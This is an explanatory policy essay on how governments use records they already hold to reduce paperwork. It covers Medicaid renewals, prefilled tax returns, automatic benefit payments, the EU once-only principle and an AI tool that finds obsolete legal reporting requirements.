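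States stopped removing most people from Medicaid during the pandemic and resumed full eligibility checks in April 2023. GAO's *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* (2025) reports that 27 million people, about a third of those enrolled, then lost coverage. The share was below 20% in six states and above 40% in 12. Enrolment fell by less because many people returned or newly enrolled. According to *US Coverage Changes During Medicaid Unwinding in 2023*, the median state ended coverage for the equivalent of 26.6% of its enrollees in the first year, but its enrolment fell by only 14%.

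Some of the losses came from errors in automatic renewal. Children qualify at higher family incomes than their parents do, so a state has to check each person separately. GAO reports that CMS found 29 states checking whole households instead. A child who was clearly eligible could lose coverage because a parent's eligibility was in question. CMS estimated that about 420,000 eligible people lost coverage this way.

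### Why Indiana renews 7% automatically and Connecticut 82%

CMS's *May 2026* (2026) covers 5.7 million people who were due for renewal that month.

| State | Renewed from existing records | Lost coverage for procedural reasons | Still undecided at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 82% | 4% | 4% |
| Washington | 82% | 10% | 1% |
| North Carolina | 59% | 4% | 34% |
| California | 43% | 19% | 22% |
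| Texas | 10% | 23% | 8% |
| Indiana | 7% | 46% | 37% |
| All states | 48% | 15% | 13% |

Nationally, 20% of the people due for renewal in one month kept their coverage by returning a form, while 15%, or about 850,000 people, lost it over paperwork. When a state had to send a form, about three people lost coverage for procedural reasons for every four who renewed.

States that renew more people automatically tend to cut off fewer for procedural reasons. In the 13 states, counting Washington, D.C., that renewed at least 70% from existing records, the median rate of procedural losses was 10%. In the 13 that renewed fewer than 40% this way, it was 16%. The second group also had more undecided cases, a median of 16% against 1%, and some of those people will probably lose coverage later. But Pennsylvania renewed only 20% automatically and cut off 7% for procedural reasons, with 27% undecided.

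Data from before the pandemic don't show the same pattern. *Variation in Procedural Denials of Medicaid Eligibility Across States* found that in 2019 the median procedural denial rate was 11.1% in states that automated at least three quarters of renewals and 3.5% in states that automated less than a quarter. Only 13 states had good enough data, and the difference could be due to chance. *Duration and Continuity of Medicaid Enrollment Before the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that people in states using automatic reviews dropped out and came back less often, but stayed covered for a shorter time on average.

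One possible reason for these mixed results is that software can close cases automatically as well as renew them. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert et al., 2026) reports that 44 states have systems that end coverage on or soon after the due date if no renewal information has come in. Most states now try to flag documents they have received but not processed. In Missouri, 333,265 people lost coverage between January 2025 and February 2026, 92% of them for procedural reasons, and legal advocates say the state has sometimes cut off clients who sent their paperwork on time (Quinn, 2026).

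A 2025 rule change gives better evidence than comparing states. Temporary federal waivers had let states renew people's coverage more easily, for instance by relying on a food stamp decision. Several waivers expired on 30 June 2025. States could keep some of these methods permanently, but California and New Hampshire dropped most of them. According to Georgetown CCF's *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026), the automatic renewal rate fell within one quarter from 78% to 36% in California and from 74% to 27% in New Hampshire. No other state's rate fell by more than ten percentage points.

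The share of people who kept their coverage fell too, from 91% to 69% in California and from 87% to 64% in New Hampshire. Among Californians who lost coverage, the share who lost it for procedural reasons rose from 65% to 82%. The records that the states were willing and allowed to rely on changed that summer, while their computer systems presumably got no worse. Hundreds of thousands of people may have had to fill in forms as a result.

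Indiana has the same federal duty as Connecticut. Its software also starts by searching electronic data, including a commercial payroll database called The Work Number, according to a State of Indiana manual. A duty to check records doesn't help much if a state holds few of them, or considers them too old or too doubtful to use. Indiana's 7% is also from a single month, so it may not be typical of the whole year.

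### The same data can lead to more questions

Brooks and colleagues also found that 14 states check income data between renewals, most often every quarter. If the data suggest that someone no longer qualifies, she has to prove that she does. Only five of the 14 states give her at least 30 days to do so. Someone might therefore avoid a form at renewal but get a letter in February asking for proof because she worked extra shifts before Christmas.

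States have so far used AI more to read documents than to avoid asking for them. In the same survey, five states used AI to extract information from uploads and only one used it to improve data matching. Reading uploads faster helps people who have already found their payslips, but better matching could mean they don't have to look for them.

Congress has also moved towards more paperwork. It has required the six-month renewals that start in January 2027 and delayed for ten years the enforcement of many parts of a 2024 rule meant to simplify enrolment. Galewitz (2026) reports in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* that people are losing coverage because of paperwork in Nebraska, which started the new work rule early.

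### Prefilled tax returns

In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds tell the tax authority what they paid each person, and the authority uses the figures to fill in that person's return. Taxpayers can see their returns online in March and usually have until 1 May to correct them. If they do nothing, the return stands. An employee with a mortgage and no unusual deductions may have nothing to add.

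Besides connecting databases, Denmark simplified its tax rules. Both Denmark and Norway simplified how income is computed before they introduced prefilled returns, and Norway also cut the number of deductions and allowances (Tax Policy Center, 2024). A deduction for charitable gifts, for instance, is hard to prefill unless charities report their donors. A government can solve this by removing the deduction or by making charities report, but reporting gives charities more paperwork.

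*Automatic Tax Filing* (Goodman, Lim and colleagues, 2022) cites figures showing that over 70% of taxpayers in Spain received a prefilled tax return, and about half of those left it unchanged. California mailed prefilled returns to about 50,000 people a year in a pilot from 2003 to 2005. Only a fifth used them, but those who did were very satisfied. The state expanded the programme until 2013 and then ended it.

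Accepting a prefilled return doesn't prove that it's correct, since some people won't look closely. To measure accuracy, Goodman and colleagues simulated prefilled returns for 2019 with a sample of 358,800 real US returns. They used only what the IRS could have known from that year's reports by employers, banks and others and from the taxpayer's return the year before. They then compared each simulated return with the one the person filed.

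One study estimated that the IRS could have prefilled between 66 and 75 million returns accurately, or 42% to 48% of the total, depending on the measure. The lower figure counts returns for which the calculated tax was within $100 of the tax the person reported. The higher figure counts returns with none of 22 situations that would make a prefilled return wrong, such as a new baby or income that nobody else had reported. More than 40% of the people whose returns could have been prefilled accurately had paid someone to prepare them.

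Prefilling worked best for people with simple finances. Among single people without dependants who earned under $100,000, had only wages and claimed no unusual deductions, about 80% of prefilled returns were accurate. The success rate was between 60% and 80% for the poorest tenth of filers and between 10% and 30% for the richest tenth.

An imperfect prefilled return can still save work. More than half of the returns that failed had only one problem, so the taxpayer would have had to correct one line or add one schedule. For someone with a new baby, the correction might take a few minutes.

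People who accept a pre-calculated tax return without checking it can also pay more than they owe. When the calculated tax was wrong, it was too high about two thirds of the time, typically by $1,700. But random audits from 2014 suggest that when a taxpayer and an employer reported different wages, the employer's figure was right nearly half the time.

### The self-employed gain least

Self-employment was the most common reason for failure in the US simulation and affected 17% of all taxpayers. A client may report what she paid a plumber, but nobody reports what the plumber spent on pipes or how far he drove for work. However good the tax authority's software was, he would have to add these himself and keep the records to prove them.

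Gig workers have a similar problem with Medicaid. Their pay records may not fit states' templates, according to SriVani Ganti, an executive at a company that helps health plans contact their members (Steinzor, 2026, in *FAQ*).

Better data processing has helped HMRC, Britain's tax authority, to ask employees for almost no information and the self-employed for more. Employers deduct the right tax from most employees' pay, so most people don't file a return. A sole trader with the same income may now have to send HMRC four quarterly updates as well as an annual return.

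Employers do part of the paperwork that employees no longer have to do, at a higher relative cost for small firms. The total burden probably still falls, since one payroll report can replace work by several people and offices. But Goodman and colleagues point out that US employers and banks might have to send their reports earlier to make prefilling possible.

### Payments without an application

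An office that holds the information needed to fill in someone's form may also be able to pay them without one. Since 2015, Austria has paid its family allowance without an application for most children born there, using the record of the birth.

The United States tried something similar in 2021, when the IRS paid half of that year's child tax credit in monthly instalments. Most parents received the payments without applying, because the IRS used their latest tax return. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, reported in 2022 that 98% of the payments it reviewed had gone to eligible people. But about 4.1 million eligible taxpayers missed out on some $3.7 billion, and 1.5 million others received $1.1 billion they weren't entitled to.

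Old data could leave a parent worse off. If a child had moved in with the other parent since the last tax return, the IRS might send the instalments to the parent the child had left. That parent could then have to repay the money the following spring, after spending it. Congress limited repayment for people on low incomes, which reduced this harm but didn't remove it. The parent now living with the child could still claim the credit, but only by filing a return.

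People who don't file tax returns are the hardest to reach with prefilled ones, and some of them are owed money. In the simulation by Goodman and colleagues, 7.5 million people who apparently had no duty to file were due refunds averaging $390. Prefilled returns could show them these refunds, but would also show another 4.2 million people, who should have filed, that they seemed to owe tax.

Agencies can also move people between programmes automatically when their circumstances change, which is a smaller step than automatic payment. A child whose family earns slightly too much for Medicaid may qualify for the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP). Ten of the 33 jurisdictions examined in *Children's Enrollment in Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) Coverage* transferred such children automatically after checking existing records. In the others, a family could have to apply again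 after a raise of a few dollars an hour.

### Supplying data only once

European governments use the term "once-only principle" for the idea that people should give the state information once and offices should then share it. An EU regulation of 2018 applies this across borders to procedures such as registering a car or applying for a student grant. At a person's request, an office in one country is supposed to fetch a document from another, and the person can look at it before the office uses it. The system was due in December 2023, but many countries weren't ready.

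Dutch government offices generally have to use the national population register, and residents can refuse to give them facts it already contains. This spares most people a lot of repetition. But *The Digital Cage*, a 2018 study by Peeters and Widlak, describes how the register could exclude people from services when its information about them was wrong or missing.

A Dutch case from the 1990s shows how far the effects of a false record can spread. A man named Romet reported that his driving licence had been stolen. Over the next year or so, other people used it to register 1,737 vehicles in his name. He received tax demands and fines, and lost his welfare benefit because officials assumed that anyone with so many cars must have money. The authorities refused to cancel the registrations retroactively. In *Romet v. the Netherlands* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the authorities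 had violated his right to private life.

Asking a person the same question five times is wasteful, but it also gives her five chances to correct a mistake. Under a once-only rule, she may have only one chance, and she may not know about it. The EU's preview is a sensible safeguard because it lets her see the record before an error in it can harm her. The safeguard would be stronger if a correction made in one office reached all the others.

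### Searching the law for obsolete reports

AI can also help governments find requirements they no longer need. Researchers at Stanford University built a tool called STARA for this. It splits a legal code into provisions, adds the definitions and cross-references each one depends on, and uses a language model to identify the provisions that meet a given criterion, such as requiring a report.

*Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI tool STARA found 528 required reports in San Francisco's municipal codes and resolutions, which run to about 16 million words. One was a report on newspaper racks, due every two years. According to Apolitical, the city's lawyers checked every result by hand, and the city could change 488 of the requirements by passing a law. After consulting city departments, the lawyers proposed deleting or merging 36% of the 488,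 or about 175.

In July 2026, the city's Board of Supervisors repealed many of them, passing the 362-page ordinance by seven votes to four (Mission Local, 2026). Opponents objected that it was too broad for a single vote, and one said she had used an AI model to understand it. Amendments restored some reports, including those on sexual harassment and domestic violence. But the city will now audit its use of surveillance technology every five years instead of every year, which one supervisor considered a loss for civil liberties.

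The Stanford group has since searched 500 million words of law from all 50 states. According to Stanford HAI's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026), the number of required reports in California grew by 400% between 2000 and 2025, and 30% of the ongoing ones may never have been completed. Maryland agencies thought 20% of their required reports could be dropped or merged. The governor of New York ordered a review of outdated requirements in July 2026, based partly on this work, but the order itself doesn't repeal any of them.

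Government staff prepare most of these reports, so repealing them spares the public little or no work directly. Surani and colleagues suggest using the tool on permits and fees, which would matter more to a shop owner. The tool makes it easier to find requirements to repeal, but it doesn't remove the risk of blame for repealing them. Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026), in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, argue that agencies suffer more for harm they allowed than for delays and costs they imposed.

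### Why requests shrank in some programmes and grew in others

| Programme | Duty to use existing data first | If the person does nothing | Who already holds the facts | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid renewals | Yes | Coverage continues if the records are enough, and otherwise may end | Employers and other benefit offices, for many people | Fewer where states use the records |
| Danish tax returns | The tax authority prefills as a matter of routine | The return stands | Employers, banks and pension funds | Fewer |
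| Robodebt | No; officials stopped asking employers | The software could raise a debt | Employers, but the department held only totals | More |
| WISeR | No | Medicare doesn't pay | The clinic | More |
| Making Tax Digital | No | Penalties, after the first year | Mostly the taxpayer | More |

A legal duty to use existing data seems to help, but it can't be enough. Every state has the same duty in Medicaid, yet automatic renewal rates range from 7% to 82%. What happened in California and New Hampshire suggests that detailed rules about which records count matter more than the general duty.

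It probably also matters who bears the loss from an error. If the Danish tax authority gets a return wrong and the taxpayer says nothing, the authority may lose revenue, so it has a reason to get good data. Under Robodebt, a person who did not challenge a wrong debt was left owing the money. Medicaid contains both arrangements. An enrollee who never opens her post keeps her coverage if the state finds her wages in a database, but can lose it if the state doesn't.

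Governments can also change these incentives. The US law that created the Medicaid work rule will require many states to pay part of the cost of food stamps if they make too many payment errors. The error rate counts overpayments and underpayments, but not refusals of eligible people. A cautious state could respond by asking for more payslips, even if its data are already good.

Rewards for savings could explain some of the cases. The companies in WISeR earn more when Medicare pays for less, and Robodebt had a savings target. But every state saves money when someone leaves Medicaid, and many still renew most people automatically. Savings may have more effect when a contract or budget depends on them than when they are only a possible benefit.

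Who is spared from supplying information depends most on whether someone else already reports it. This fits the difference between employees and the self-employed in Britain, and the gap in the US simulation between people with only wages and everyone else. It also explains why WISeR had to ask for records, since only the clinic had them.

Robodebt is only an apparent exception, because although employers had reported the wages, they reported totals, and the benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight. Denmark and Norway avoided some of this trouble by simplifying their tax rules to suit the information they could get. Australia could have done the same by assessing benefits on annual income, although support would then have come more slowly to someone who had just lost her job.

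These comparisons cover a few programmes, chosen partly for their striking results, and the conditions tend to occur together. A government that trusts its records enough to prefill a tax return may also be less inclined to punish people who don't reply. The best test would change one condition at a time, as the expiry of the Medicaid waivers nearly did.
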